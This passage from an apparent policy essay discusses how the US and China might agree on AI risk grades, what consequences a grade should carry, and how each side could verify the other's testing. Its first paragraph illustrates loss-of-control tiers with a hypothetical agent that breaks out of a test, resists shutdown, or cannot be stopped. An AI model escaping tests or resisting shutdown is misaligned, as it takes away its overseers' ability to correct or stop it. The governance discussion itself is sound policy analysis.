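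For risks that are hard to quantify, Caputo and colleagues suggest tiers based on scenarios, with a complete disaster at the top and partial versions below. For loss of control, a low tier could be an agent that breaks out of a test, a higher tier could be one that also resists shutdown, and the top tier could be one that nobody can stop. Chinese and American engineers could probably agree more easily on which of these had happened than on a probability. This should encourage people who trust the overlap in risk terms, and those who favor technical work could use the scenarios without calling them grades.

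The consequences of a grade matter as much as its threshold. If a grade has no consequences, governments can agree on a scale just for the sake of a summit statement, as skeptics expect. But severe consequences give each side a reason to grade its own systems too low. Weng Chunlu, a doctoral student at the Communist Party's Central Party School, proposes some of the most severe in *From second-order prevention to fourth-order avoidance* (2025). Weng would grade systems by their abilities and require monthly audits for models that can write code by themselves. Any region that detected an extreme risk could force a freeze on certain functions of similar systems worldwide until they passed an assessment.

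Such a freeze might stop a dangerous flaw from spreading. It would also let one country halt another's AI industry with a false alarm, and neither the US nor China is likely to give the other that power. A smaller consequence, such as a phone call within 24 hours, is more realistic. Making the call would do a country little harm, so officials would have less reason to hide an accident, though embarrassment might still keep them from reporting it.

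Each side would also want to check what the other reports. This is the hardest problem for people who rely on shared terms, because a country can use a term as agreed and still lie about the facts. Sun, who favors common grading, acknowledges that verification and distrust are serious obstacles in arms control.

American testers can currently check Chinese models more easily than Chinese testers can check American ones. Anyone can download China's open-weight models and examine them without permission, while the leading American models are mostly closed, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer them in China. Neither government can examine the other's unreleased models, which may be the most dangerous.

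The two countries could start by running the same harmless test on the same open-weight model and comparing results. This would reveal no secrets and would show whether their testers measure the same thing. If the results differed, a common grade would mean little until they found out why. If the results matched, each side would have some reason to trust the other's methods, but it would still have to take the other's word about which models it had tested that way.
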